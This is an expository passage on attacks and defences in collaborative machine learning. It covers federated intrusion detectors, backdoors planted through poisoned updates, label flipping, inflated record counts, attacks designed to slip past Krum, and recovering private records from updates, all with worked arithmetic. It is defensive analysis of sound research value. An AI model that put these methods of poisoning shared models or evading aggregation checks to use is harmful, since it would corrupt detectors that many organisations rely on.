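A car gains most from its collaborators in places it cannot see, but there it has nothing to check their reports against. CAD cannot find a conflict in an area hidden from every honest car, and ROBOSAC and CP-uniGuard can even favour the false result. Suppose a car detects eight objects, and honest collaborators add four that it couldn't see. By Yu and colleagues' measure, the agreement between the car's own result and the combined one is 8/12 = 0.67. If an attacker adds a fifth, invented object, the score drops to 8/13 = 0.62, and a test lenient enough to accept the four real additions would probably accept this one too. If the attacker erases one of the four real additions instead, the score rises to 8/11 = 0.73. The outlier-resistant averaging that some federated learning systems use would not solve the problem, because a real cyclist whom only one car can see is also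 an outlier.

Zhang, Zhang and Mao consider attacks in blind spots less dangerous because the hidden objects tend to be far away. In their example, the nearest false detection was more than 20 metres from the victim. That distance may be typical of cars hidden behind other traffic several lanes away, but a pedestrian behind a parked van can be two or three metres from the car's path. If a second car or a roadside sensor also had a view of that pavement, the car could compare two reports. If they disagree about whether someone is there, the car still can't tell which is false, but it can slow down until it has its own view.

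## One intrusion detector trained across many networks

Connected cars can check one another because they measure the same street, but the hospital, the bank and the university each watch a different network, so none of them can use its own records to check another's. Pooling is still useful because each has examples of attacks that the others haven't seen, and a detector can learn from all of them. Federated learning lets them train a single detector on all three sets of records without moving the data. A false model update is a larger risk than a false alert because it changes the detector that every member uses from then on, while a false alert misleads its recipients about only one event.

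### Averaging the members' models

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the usual method, federated averaging or FedAvg. They worked at Google and had phones in mind, but Busnel and Lavaur (2025), in *Federated Learning and Network Security*, describe the same five steps for an intrusion detector:

1. The coordinator sends the current detector to the members, or to a random selection of them.
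2. Each member trains it on its own traffic, adjusting the detector's parameters little by little to reduce its mistakes.
3. Each member sends back the adjusted parameters.
4. The coordinator averages them.
5. It sends out the averaged detector, and the next round begins.

In step 4, members with more records count for more. If member *k* has *n*k records and returns the parameters *w*k, and all the members in the round have *n* records between them, the new detector is

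*w* = sum over all members of (*n*k / *n*) × *w*k.

One parameter, the weight the detector gives to failed logins, might start the round at 2.0. The hospital has 1,000 records and returns 2.4, the bank has 3,000 and returns 2.2, and the university has 6,000 and returns 1.9. The coordinator weights each value by that network's share of the records, so the new value is 0.1 × 2.4 + 0.3 × 2.2 + 0.6 × 1.9 = 2.04. A real detector may have a million such parameters, and the coordinator averages each one the same way.

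Averaging two neural networks often doesn't produce a working network. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks to read handwritten digits, each on a different set of 600 images. The average was much worse than either network when the two had started from different random parameters, but better than both when they had started from the same ones. The coordinator therefore begins every round by sending everyone the same detector.

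The method also coped well with uneven data in their experiments, where some participants had far more examples than others or examples of different kinds. But they treated participants who send corrupted updates as beyond the scope of their work. Busnel and Lavaur add that organisations which share an intrusion detector may differ even more than phones do, in their traffic, their security products and sometimes the design of their models. Models with different designs can't be averaged.

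### What an update can reveal

An update can't contain more information than the records behind it. McMahan and colleagues expect it to contain much less, but it can still contain quite a lot. In their example, a simple text model has one parameter for each word. Training changes only the parameters of words that occur in the text, so anyone who sees the update can list the words the user typed. Updates to an intrusion detector with one parameter for each network port would likewise reveal which ports a member's machines use.

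In the worst case, the coordinator can recover a whole record. Suppose that a simple detector multiplies each input *x*i by a weight, adds a constant, and turns the result into a probability *p* that the event is an attack. One training step on one record changes each weight by

*r* × (*y* − *p*) × *x*i,

where *r* is the step size and *y* is 1 for an attack and 0 for normal traffic. The same step changes the constant by *r* × (*y* − *p*). Dividing the first change by the second leaves *x*i. If the weight for failed logins rises by 2.8 and the constant by 0.08, the record showed 35 failed logins. The coordinator can do this for every input without knowing the step size, and the direction of the change in the constant also tells it whether the member had labelled the record an attack.

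A member normally trains on thousands of records in many steps, which blends their effects. McMahan and colleagues say the summed update of a large neural network is harder to attack, but not safe. An attacker may also settle for learning whether a particular record was among the training data, which is called membership inference. In *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a survey of more than 200 papers, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) warn that uneven data makes this easier, because a record that only one member could have had stands out.

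The other members can also learn something if they know the record counts, because they can subtract their own contributions from the average, as they could from the encrypted total described earlier.

### Three clusters on one computer

*FedMon* (Zehra, Syed and Faseeha, 2025) used federated averaging to monitor Kubernetes clusters. Kubernetes is software that runs applications across a group of machines, called a cluster, with each application in its own container. Containers on the same machine share the core of the operating system, so an intruder who breaks out of one may be able to take over the others. It is very hard to do this without making unusual requests to the operating system, and FedMon's monitors record those requests along with network events.

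Each cluster condenses its recordings into counts, timings and short sequences. The clusters use these to train a shared neural network called a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress normal activity into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. Each cluster then adds its own isolation forest, which splits the data at random and treats an event as suspicious if it takes only a few splits to separate it from the rest. The autoencoder and the forest produce a joint score, and FedMon can slow down or block the suspicious requests when that score is high.

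The researchers ran three small clusters on a single computer, all with the same standard web server and database. They attacked each cluster differently, with hidden cryptocurrency mining, theft of data, or a connection that gives an outsider control of the machine. Of FedMon's alarms, 94% were real (its precision), and it detected 91% of the attacks (its recall). Exchanging updates used over 60% less bandwidth than sending all the condensed recordings to one place.

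Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are in the test, which Zehra and colleagues don't report. If half the test events were attacks, the two figures imply false alarms on 5.8% of normal events. In a network where one event in a thousand is an attack, the same detector would have a precision of about 1.5%.

It's also unclear how much the clusters gained by training together. Zehra and colleagues mention clusters that train alone and a central detector that receives everything as comparisons, but they give no precision or recall for either. They credit collaboration for the rise in FedMon's scores from round to round, but a detector that trained alone would also improve at first because it had trained for longer. And since the shared network learns what normal activity looks like, three clusters with the same applications had less to learn from one another than three companies would.

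In another test, a cluster sent malicious updates in the third round. Accuracy fell under plain averaging but held up under Krum, a rule that keeps a single update that is close to the others. The design also includes secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the coordinator, and Zehra and colleagues don't explain how the coordinator can then compare them.

### Three ways to poison a detector

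Label flipping is the easiest way to corrupt a shared model. The attacker changes only the labels on some of his records, for example marking attacks as normal traffic, and then trains and reports as an honest member would. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) points out that he doesn't need to know the model's design or what data the others have. In that study's image experiments, the attacker labels aeroplanes as birds so that the shared model will confuse the two. The researchers measured how many aeroplanes the model still recognised as well as its overall accuracy, because a targeted attack may barely change overall accuracy. If password-guessing attacks make up 1% of a network's traffic, a detector that labels them all as normal loses only one percentage point of accuracy.

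An attacker can also skip the training and make up its update. Suppose the university in the earlier example wants the shared detector to ignore failed logins. It knows or guesses that the other two members will contribute 0.1 × 2.4 + 0.3 × 2.2 = 0.90 to the average, so it returns −1.5, which contributes −0.90 and makes the new weight zero. The hospital has only a tenth of the records, so it would have to return −18 to do the same, which a coordinator might notice. It could instead return an unremarkable 0 and claim to have 81,000 records, which would make the average 0.2. Plain averaging doesn't limit how far one member can move the result, and the coordinator can't check how many records a member has.

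A backdoor makes the detector err only on a pattern the attacker chooses, such as the traffic of his own malware. The detector otherwise works normally, so its users have little reason to suspect anything. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2020) planted a backdoor without taking over any member.

Their target was *DÏoT* (2018), a system for detecting infected household devices. A router in each home learns how each type of device, such as a weather station, normally communicates, and the routers combine what they have learned about each type by federated averaging. DÏoT's designers had foreseen that an infected device could forge traffic to teach the model that attacks are normal. They assumed that devices would be clean when training began and that nobody had broken into the routers.

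Nguyen and colleagues attacked through infected devices, without compromising the routers. Each device mixed small amounts of attack traffic from Mirai, malware that infects household devices, into its normal traffic. On average, the attack traffic could reach about 37% of the volume of normal traffic before the detector flagged it. Below that level, the router accepted the attack traffic as normal and trained on it, which made it a fooled monitor in the terms used earlier.

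The researchers simulated 100 routers by dividing up recorded traffic from a weather station. When 20 of them had an infected device that added 35% attack traffic, the shared detector accepted all the malicious traffic as normal but still classified all the normal traffic correctly. The attack worked less well when only 5% of the routers had an infected device.

Two kinds of defence failed. In the first, the coordinator sorted the updates into two groups by similarity and discarded the smaller group. With 25 poisoned routers out of 100, this worked when the infected devices added 30% attack traffic. At 20%, the poisoned updates were similar enough to honest ones to get through, and after three rounds the detector missed all the malicious traffic. In the second, the coordinator shrank unusually large updates and added random noise to the result. The backdoor was still complete after four rounds,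 and at the highest noise level the detector raised false alarms on almost 6% of normal traffic. Nguyen and colleagues suggest better filtering at the routers, which have access to the traffic itself. An honest household has no reason to object, but the filter would have to recognise attack traffic that the existing detector already misses.

### Two hundred honest trees against a hundred

In *BRFID*, Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026) tested what one hostile member can do to a detector that uses voting instead of averaging. They simulated three members and gave each a share of CICIDS2017, a widely used collection of labelled network traffic that includes floods of requests, password guessing and attacks on websites. To make the data uneven, they gave 60% of the records of each attack type to one member and shared out the rest.

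Each member trained a random forest of 100 decision trees. A decision tree classifies an event through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the connection lasted longer than two seconds, and a forest takes a majority vote of its trees. The coordinator combined all 300 trees into one large forest that voted the same way, with no averaging.

The hostile member flipped a random share of its labels before training. Muallem and colleagues then measured the accuracy of its own forest and of the joint one on the same test records:

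| Labels flipped | Hostile member's own forest | Joint forest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.82% | 99.94% |
| 40% | 97.65% | 99.94% |
| 60% | 84.33% | 99.96% |

The joint forest's accuracy never changed by more than 0.02 percentage points, or two extra mistakes in 10,000 events. The hostile member supplied 100 trees and the honest members together supplied 200, so even if every hostile tree is wrong, the joint verdict is correct as long as just over three-quarters of the honest trees are right.

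That condition holds only if both honest members have learned to recognise the attack. Suppose only the bank has seen a new kind of intrusion. Its 100 trees vote to raise the alarm, but the 200 trees of the hospital and the university vote against, so the joint forest misses the intrusion even when everyone is honest. Majority voting protects members from a single liar, but it also overrules a single member that has seen something new, and learning from such a member was the main reason to train together. The experiment avoided this case because it shared out part of every attack type among the members. Pooling could also add little in the experiment, since each honest-looking forest scored between 99.89% and 99.96% alone before the attack began.

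Muallem and colleagues focus more on the middle column. A coordinator with its own labelled test records could test each member's forest and suspect any that scores badly. They estimate that this would expose the hostile member once it flips 40% of its labels. At 20%, its forest scores 99.82%, only about a tenth of a percentage point below those of honest members, so the coordinator gets almost no warning. A hostile member could lower its score even less by relabelling just one rare attack type. It also doesn't have to use the damaged forest itself, so the damage doesn't harm it.

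The 84.33% is hard to reconcile with the procedure Muallem and colleagues describe. With only two labels, flipping a random 60% of them is the same as flipping them all and then flipping a random 40% back. If training treats both labels alike, the forest should therefore behave like the one in the 40% row with every verdict reversed, and score about 100 − 97.65 = 2.35%. Perhaps they flipped only attack labels, which would fit their remark that the hostile forest learns to treat attacks as harmless. In either case the honest trees could outvote the hostile ones, but the strength of the warning signal would be quite different.

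Muallem and colleagues acknowledge that they ran a single simulation and plan to repeat it with different random choices. Their traffic data is also nine years old. Most importantly, the result doesn't carry over to federated averaging, where a false update changes the parameters that every member uses. They expect a hostile member to do measurable harm there and have left that test for later.

### Checking a member without seeing its data

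Busnel and Lavaur say that checking updates against the coordinator's test records is often impractical when members have uneven data, because the coordinator would need to know what each member's traffic looks like to assemble a fair test. If the records contain no examples of the attacks that only the bank has seen, the bank's model gains nothing from recognising them and may even score worst. Comparing the updates with one another instead can also count against the bank, as noted earlier.

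Members could also test one another's models on their own records and rate them. Busnel and Lavaur describe a system called RADAR that uses these ratings to decide how much each member's model counts. This requires no common test set, and the system can group members with similar traffic because they tend to rate each other's models highly. But a hostile member can falsify its ratings, much as colluding sensors rate each other highly in an alert exchange. Members also have to let the others run their models, which reveals more than sharing only an averaged model.

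An attacker can make all these checks harder by acting gradually. Busnel and Lavaur mention attacks that raise the share of poisoned data a little in each round, so the shared detector drifts from its original state without any sudden change.

Muallem and colleagues certainly overstate the case when they write that existing research on federated intrusion detection does not test hostile members at all. They cite Bunko, Johnstone and colleagues (2026), *A survey of privacy-preserving federated learning for intrusion detection systems*, whose abstract says only that most of this research relies on keeping the data where it is and adds few other privacy protections, although the systems remain open to poisoning and to attempts to infer the data. Nguyen and colleagues had attacked such a detector six years earlier. Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel (2025), *Investigating the Impact of Label-flipping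 Attacks against Federated Learning*, studied label flipping in detail, and Thein, Shiraishi and Morii, *Personalized federated learning-based intrusion detection system*, examined poisoning of detectors that are adapted to each member. Muallem and colleagues themselves mention a trust-based defence by Yang and colleagues that raised accuracy on poisoned CICIDS2017 data from 84.3% to 97.1%, though with evenly distributed data.

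Tests on separate, working networks are harder to find. FedMon's three clusters all ran on one computer, and Nguyen's and Muallem's teams divided existing recordings among simulated members.

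## Four ways of combining model updates when some members are hostile

A coordinator that averages model updates lets a single member set the result, as the university did with its −1.5. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that no weighted sum of updates, whatever the weights, withstands even one Byzantine member. Coordinators who expect hostile members therefore need a different kind of rule, which researchers call robust aggregation.

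### Mean, median, trimmed mean and Krum

Suppose *n* members send updates *u*1 to *u*n, each a list of proposed changes to all the model's parameters. The coordinator could use any of these rules:

- The mean is (*u*1 + *u*2 + … + *u*n) / *n*. Federated averaging is this rule with extra weight for members that have more records.
- The coordinate median takes one parameter at a time, sorts the *n* proposed changes and keeps the middle one. If *n* is even, it averages the middle two.
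- The trimmed mean also takes one parameter at a time. It drops the *b* highest and *b* lowest changes and returns (sum of the rest) / (*n* − 2*b*).
- Krum compares whole updates. It gives each update *u*k a score, the sum of ‖*u*k − *u*j‖² over the *n* − *f* − 2 updates *u*j closest to it, and keeps only the update with the lowest score.

In Krum's formula, ‖*u*k − *u*j‖² is the sum of the squared differences between two updates over all parameters, and *f* is the number of hostile members the coordinator is set to withstand. Krum compares every pair of members, so its computation grows with the square of the number of members.

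Take a model with one parameter and five members. Four honest members send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and a hostile one sends −10. With *b* = 1 and *f* = 1, the results are:

- mean: (0.9 + 1.0 + 1.1 + 1.3 − 10) / 5 = −1.14
- median: the middle of −10, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, which is 1.0
- trimmed mean: (0.9 + 1.0 + 1.1) / 3 = 1.0
- Krum: each score covers two neighbours. The honest updates score 0.05, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.13, and the hostile one 239.81, so Krum keeps 1.0.

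The honest members' average is 1.075, so three of the rules come close to it, while the mean has the wrong sign.

If the hostile member sends 0.7 instead, nothing looks wrong, because 0.7 is no further from its nearest neighbour than the honest 1.3 is. All four rules give 1.0. Without the hostile member, the mean would have been 1.075, and the median and trimmed mean would both have been 1.05. Sending 0.7 therefore lowers the median and trimmed mean by 0.05, the same amount as sending −10, because these rules depend on which side of the honest values the hostile value falls, but not on how far away it is.

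A robust rule limits a hostile member's influence but doesn't remove it. *SpectralKrum* (2025) points out that changes too small to notice in any one parameter can add up to a large change in the model. In a model with 30,000 parameters, a shift of 0.05 in each moves the model a distance of 0.05 × √30,000, or about 8.7.

### A monitor of engine wear

*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) compares the four rules on a monitor that predicts when jet engines will fail. Airlines could train such a monitor together, but they regard their engines' sensor readings as commercially sensitive. The researchers gave each of four members 50 simulated engines from NASA, each of which runs until it fails. Two members had engines whose compressors wear out, and the other two also had engines with failing fans.

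The shared model is a small neural network with 30,018 parameters. It uses readings from 17 sensors over the engine's most recent 30 operating cycles to estimate how many cycles the engine has left and predict whether it will fail within the next 30. Mitra and colleagues trained the model for 50 rounds and repeated each test five times with different random choices.

In the backdoor attack, one member added an unusually cold temperature reading to some of its training examples and labelled them healthy. The monitor was then supposed to pass a failing engine whenever that reading appeared. In the other attacks, hostile members tried to ruin the monitor altogether, either by swapping the labels for imminent and distant failure or by reversing their updates and enlarging them. The errors below are root-mean-square errors in cycles:

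| Attack | Mean | Median or trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 16.7 | 18.7 |
| One member swaps labels | 28.7 | 21.7 | 23.8 |
| One member sends −2 times its update | 73.6 | 25.3 | 23.8 |
| One member sends −10 times its update | 84.0 | 25.8 | 23.8 |
| Two members send −10 times their updates | 84.0 | 84.0 | 24.0 |
| One member plants a backdoor | 16.9 | 17.4 | 19.6 |
| Success of the backdoor | 94.9% | 49.8% | 6.4% |

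The median and the trimmed mean share a column because with four members they are the same rule. Both drop the highest and lowest values and average the other two.

When the coordinator combined updates by taking their mean, the monitor passed 94.9% of failing engines as healthy if the cold reading was present. Its error on ordinary engines rose by only 0.3 cycles, well within the variation between runs, so testing it on them would not have warned the coordinator. Mitra and colleagues recommend also testing with doctored readings. That would catch this backdoor if the coordinator thought to try a cold reading on that sensor, but an attacker could use many other patterns.

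Krum let the backdoor through least often, and blocked it completely in two of the five runs. It is also the most wasteful rule, because it discards three of the four updates in every round. With no attack, its error was 18.7 cycles, while members who trained alone averaged 17.9, so a group of honest airlines that used Krum as a precaution would have gained nothing from collaborating.

Krum's error was also the same, 23.8, in all three attacks in which one member tried to ruin the monitor. Mitra and colleagues explain that in each run Krum tended to keep the same honest member's update whatever the attacker sent. The error was about 19 in four of the five runs and about 41 in the fifth, where the update it kept came from a member whose own model fitted badly.

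Mitra and colleagues also write that plain averaging gained essentially nothing over training alone, even with honest members. They base this on a single run with an error of 17.95, but the average error over the five runs in the table is 16.6. Members who trained alone had an error of 17.9, and a model trained on everyone's data had an error of 13.8, so plain averaging closed about a third of that gap.

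### Two hostile members out of four

The median and the trimmed mean failed completely when two of the four members were hostile. Suppose the honest members send 0.9 and 1.0, and the hostile ones compute 1.1 and 1.3 but send −11 and −13. The middle two values are −11 and 0.9, which average −5.05. In the experiment, the error was 84.03 cycles in all five runs, which suggests that the monitor had stopped responding to the sensors and was giving every engine the same estimate.

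Krum seems to have withstood an attack by half the members, the share at which votes on a radio channel become worthless, because the two attackers hadn't agreed on what to send. With *n* = 4 and *f* = 1, Krum scores each update by its squared distance to its nearest neighbour alone. That distance is 0.01 for the honest updates, 0.9 and 1.0, and 4 for the hostile ones, −11 and −13, because multiplying them by −10 also moved them apart. Krum therefore keeps an honest update. If both attackers had sent −11, their distance would have been zero and Krum would have kept −11. Mitra and colleagues present this result as a stress test outside the conditions for which Krum was designed.

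A group of four with one hostile member doesn't meet those conditions, because Blanchard and colleagues' proof requires *n* to be at least 2*f* + 3, which is five when *f* = 1. When this holds, each score covers at least *f* + 1 neighbours. A hostile member has at most *f* − 1 accomplices, so at least two of those neighbours are honest, and it can get a low score only by staying close to them. With four members, it needs to resemble only one honest update. The proof therefore doesn't cover the 6.4% result, which was measured for one attack on one dataset.

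A small change to Krum makes a guarantee possible for four members. According to *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022), if each score covers one more neighbour, the rule can withstand any *f* below half of *n*. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives a limit for the damage. The squared distance between the result and the honest members' average is at most

6 × (1 + *f* / (*n* − 2*f*)) × (variance of the honest updates).

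With one hostile member among four, the factor in front of the variance is 9, so the result can be up to three standard deviations from the honest average. For the five updates in the earlier example, the factor is 8 and the honest standard deviation is 0.148, so the result must be between 0.66 and 1.49. It therefore can't be −10, but it could be 0.7.

Mitra and colleagues repeated their tests with six members, enough for the original proof to cover one hostile member. The backdoor succeeded 45.8% of the time under the mean, 18.2% under the trimmed mean, 11.6% under the median and 3.4% under Krum. The mean also improved, because one member among six has less weight than one among four.

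With two hostile members out of six, the error was 84.0 cycles under the trimmed mean, 37.3 under the median and 20.6 under Krum. The trimmed mean failed because it dropped only one value at each end, which left one of the two hostile values in the average. Dropping two would have made it identical to the median. Setting Krum's *f* to 2 barely changed its error, although the proof requires seven members for that setting.

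All the rules did worse on engines that operate under six different flight conditions. With four members, the backdoor succeeded 99.9% of the time under the mean, 92.6% under the median or trimmed mean, and 16.1% under Krum. When one member swapped labels, Krum's error was 31.5 cycles, higher than the mean's 28.1. Krum's error was again the same for all three attacks by a single member, so Krum was probably keeping an honest update and losing accuracy by discarding the others.

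Krum can also keep the wrong update when hostile members flip labels. *Secure and Private Federated Learning* (2025) reports that Krum and several of its variants performed poorly against this attack in tests on short messages, because the hostile members' updates aren't far from everyone else's.

### Attackers who plan for Krum

The attackers in the engine experiment did not tailor their attacks to the rule they faced. *Bypassing Krum* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) tested attackers who did, on a model that recognises images. Under Krum, a simple backdoor succeeded 7.9% of the time, close to the figure for the engines. A backdoor designed to evade Krum succeeded 100% of the time, while the model still classified 91.8% of ordinary images correctly. Under Multi-Krum, a variant that averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, the success rate rose from 5.4% to 99.7%.

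Three of the ten members in each round were hostile, which Krum's proof allows because it requires at least 2 × 3 + 3 = 9 members in that case. The proof still holds, but it concerns whether training converges despite them. A model can be close to the honest average and accurate on ordinary images and still contain a backdoor. Mitra and colleagues don't claim that Krum would withstand an attacker who knows about it, and they mention another attack, by Foroughi and colleagues, that succeeded up to 97% of the time against Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean.

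### Honest members that look hostile

Robust rules assume that honest updates resemble one another, and several recent papers list this assumption as the rules' main weakness. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) names the median, the trimmed mean and Krum among the rules that depend on it. *Fixing by Mixing* guarantees a limit on how far hostile members can move the result, but that limit grows with the variance of the honest updates, so it allows a large shift when honest members disagree widely. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues also warn that attackers can exploit such differences to manipulate the shared model.

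The same assumption can also exclude an honest member, much as the other members' trees outvoted the bank's in the joint forest. Suppose ten sites train an intrusion detector together, and only the bank has seen a new kind of break-in. For the parameter that would help to recognise it, the bank sends 1 and the other nine send 0. The median and the trimmed mean are both 0, and Krum selects an update from one of the other nine sites. The plain mean would have been 0.1, so the bank's update would have had some effect.

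*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) gives a short proof that no cleverer rule can avoid this entirely. Suppose a rule has a guarantee like the one above for up to three liars among ten members. Seven members send 0 and three send 1. If the three are lying, the variance among the honest members is zero, so the guarantee requires the rule to return exactly 0. But the coordinator would receive the same ten numbers if all the members were honest and three had seen something new. The rule must then return 0 too, although the honest average is 0.3. A rule that withstands three liars will therefore ignore three honest members who agree with one another and disagree with everyone else.

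*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) notes that Krum and Multi-Krum both need to be given the maximum number of hostile members, so the coordinator has to choose this number in advance. A high number excludes more honest members, while a low one may leave too little protection.

*PVBRF-ID* (Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers divided recorded traffic from industrial devices among ten simulated oilfield sites, giving each site a different mixture of normal traffic and 14 types of attack. They set Multi-Krum to withstand three hostile members, so it dropped three of the ten updates in every round, even though all the sites were honest. It accepted 93.5% of updates from the third of sites with the most typical mixtures, but only 40.7% from the third with the least typical. The rejected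 updates tended to come from sites with rare attack types, and the other sites had the most to learn from these.

The effect on the finished detector was small in this experiment. Aljumaily and colleagues scored each detector from 0 to 1, with every type of traffic counting equally. Multi-Krum scored 0.690, compared with 0.706 for plain averaging and 0.536 for a site that trained alone. An unusual site still got its update accepted in two rounds out of five, and most attack types probably occurred at more than one site. The loss could have been much larger if an attack had reached only one site.

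Protecting privacy may make rare attacks even harder to learn. In *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (Tory, Ali and colleagues, 2026), ten members added random noise during training to limit what anyone could infer about individual records, and the coordinator took the median of their updates. Without noise, the detection rate for the hardest attack type was 75% of the rate for the easiest. With the most noise, this ratio fell to about 21%.

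Tory and colleagues suggest that noise makes unusual honest updates harder to tell from hostile ones, so that the median suppresses both. But the coordinator used the median in every test, so the tests can't separate its effect from that of the noise. Every member also had the same mixture of attacks, so none was an honest outlier. The rarest type of attack, worms, had only five examples, so the reported 20% detection rate means that one worm was detected.

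One proposed remedy is to make the updates more alike before combining them, by replacing each with the average of its nearest neighbours. According to *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026), this mixing can improve the median and Krum on uneven data, but it takes more computation and can reduce the number of hostile members the rule withstands. The paper gives a condition under which one version of mixing helps, and that condition cannot hold if more than a ninth of the members are hostile.

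Mixing wouldn't help the bank in the example. If the coordinator averages each update with its eight nearest neighbours, the bank's 1 becomes 1/9 and the others stay at 0, so the median is still 0.

### Checking updates against trusted records

A coordinator with some reliable records of its own can compare updates with those records as well as with one another. FLTrust, as Aljumaily and colleagues summarise it, uses a small clean dataset called a root set. The coordinator trains the current model on it, which produces a reference update *r*, and weights each member's update *u* by its cosine similarity to the reference:

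cos(*u*, *r*) = (sum of *u*i × *r*i over all parameters) / (‖*u*‖ × ‖*r*‖).

The similarity is 1 if the two updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose a detector has two parameters, one for failed logins and one for unusual ports. The root set contains only examples of password guessing, so the reference is (1, 0). The hospital, which has seen both kinds of attack, sends (2, 1) and gets a similarity of 0.89. An attacker who wants the detector to ignore failed logins sends (−1, 0) and gets −1. The bank has seen only the new attack on unusual ports, so it sends (0, 2) and gets 0. Its update has no weight because the root set has no examples of that attack. A root set protects members against liars only where it contains the relevant examples.

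Aljumaily and colleagues use a more tolerant test. They accept an update if its cosine similarity to the reference is at least −0.3 and its length is at most 3.5 times the reference's, so the bank's update would pass if it met the length limit. When two of the ten sites reversed and enlarged their updates, plain averaging scored 0.091, while this test scored 0.696, about the same as without an attack. Updates from typical and unusual sites passed equally often, more than 99% of the time.

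However, the root set was a sample of 1,500 records from the same data, chosen to cover all the types of traffic, so the coordinator already had examples of everything an honest site might report. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how the test would treat a site with an attack missing from the root set, which is the problem Busnel and Lavaur raised about test records.

The tolerance also lets some harmful updates through. When three hostile sites kept their updates just inside the limits, the coordinator never rejected them, and the score fell to 0.571. Increasing the minimum similarity to 0 raised the score to 0.640, but the test then rejected 16.5% of honest updates when nobody was attacking, up from 0.9%. Multi-Krum scored 0.693 in the same comparison. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours Multi-Krum, because the attackers had tailored their updates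 to the root-set test.

A coordinator without a root set could use the previous round's combined update as its reference, but the sites could then gradually change the standard they are judged by. In Aljumaily and colleagues' test with two hostile sites, the score fell to 0.012, and the coordinator ended up rejecting 85% of the honest updates. *Spectral Sentinel* (2025) counts FLTrust's access to a trusted dataset as an extra assumption, and this result suggests that FLTrust depends heavily on that dataset.

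The root-set test failed to stop a backdoor attack because the backdoor updates were small and pointed in roughly the same direction as the reference. The attack succeeded 100% of the time, as it did under plain averaging. Under the trimmed mean it succeeded 5% of the time. Under Multi-Krum it succeeded completely in five of the ten runs and hardly at all in the other five.

In the engine experiment, by contrast, Krum was much better than the trimmed mean at keeping the backdoor out. This may be partly because the oilfield sites' coordinator dropped three values out of ten at each end, while the airlines' coordinator dropped only one out of four. Neither rule is reliably the better defence against backdoors.

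All these methods also require the coordinator to compare individual updates, which secure aggregation is meant to hide. Aljumaily and colleagues used such updates to guess which type of traffic was most over-represented at each site, and their first three guesses included the right answer 70% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

They therefore let each site split its update into two random-looking parts and send each part to a different server. Together, the two servers compute whether the update passes the test, and they learn little else about it unless they share their parts with each other. This takes about 19 times as much communication as plain averaging, though that figure is an estimate because the researchers simulated some of the cryptographic steps.

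### Limiting the length of updates

Clipping shortens any update that is longer than a limit *C*, without changing its direction:

clipped *u* = *u* × min(1, *C* / ‖*u*‖).

With *C* = 1.1, clipping changes the five updates from the first example to 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and −1.1. Their mean is 0.6, which is much better than the unclipped mean of −1.14 but still well below the honest average of 1.075. Clipping also reduces the honest update of 1.3 to 1.1.

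Clipping works best against attackers who rely on large updates. In the oilfield experiment, a backdoor that the hostile sites had enlarged to three times the ordinary size succeeded 87% of the time against the root-set test alone, and 5% of the time when the coordinator also clipped the updates. A backdoor of ordinary size succeeded 99% of the time despite the clipping. The researchers reduced this to 15% by adding noise and limiting the change in each parameter, but these steps also lowered the detector's overall score from 0.708 to 0.680.

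Some coordinators reject long updates instead of shortening them, which can exclude honest members. When Aljumaily and colleagues lowered their limit from 3.5 to 1.5 times the length of the reference, they rejected 43.5% of honest updates. They accepted 82.4% of updates from the most typical sites and 33.7% from the least typical. They had chosen 3.5 based on honest sites' updates in an earlier run on the same data. A coordinator who suspects that some sites are already hostile may have no such run to use.

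### Letting members keep different models

The rules so far all produce one model for everyone, so the coordinator must choose between members who disagree. *SpectralKrum* notes that when honest updates form several groups, the geometric median, a relative of the median that treats each update as a whole, may produce a compromise that suits none of them. Members could instead share only part of the model.

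Mitra and colleagues tried this with the engine monitor. The members trained the layers that read the sensors together, while each kept its own final layers, which turn the result into a prediction. When the members were honest, this reduced the error to 15.0 cycles, close to the 13.8 of a model trained on pooled data. But it didn't protect against the backdoor, which was in the shared layers. The attack succeeded against the honest members 63% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 100% in individual runs.

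Using Krum on the shared layers reduced the backdoor's success rate to 2.8%, but the error under attack rose from 15.8 to 17.6 cycles because Krum again discarded most of what the members had learned. On the engines with six flight conditions, the backdoor succeeded 14.7% of the time against the same combination.

Clustering divides the members into groups with similar updates and trains a separate shared model for each group. An unusual group of honest members can keep what it has learned, even if the coordinator can't tell whether the group is honest. A hostile group can also keep what it has learned, but it affects only its own model.

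In the engine experiment, the coordinator put two members in the same group if their updates had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. All four members ended up in one group in every run, so clustering did no better than separate final layers. Clustering wouldn't have helped the bank either. If the bank is the only site that has seen the new break-in, it may form a group of one, and the other sites would still learn nothing about the break-in.

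## Banks that search for fraud together without showing their records

A coordinator can discard or scale down a suspicious model update only if it can inspect the update. Banks have strong reasons not to allow this, because their records show who paid whom, and privacy law and competition limit what they can share. But they also have a strong reason to work together, since money launderers deliberately spread payments over several banks.

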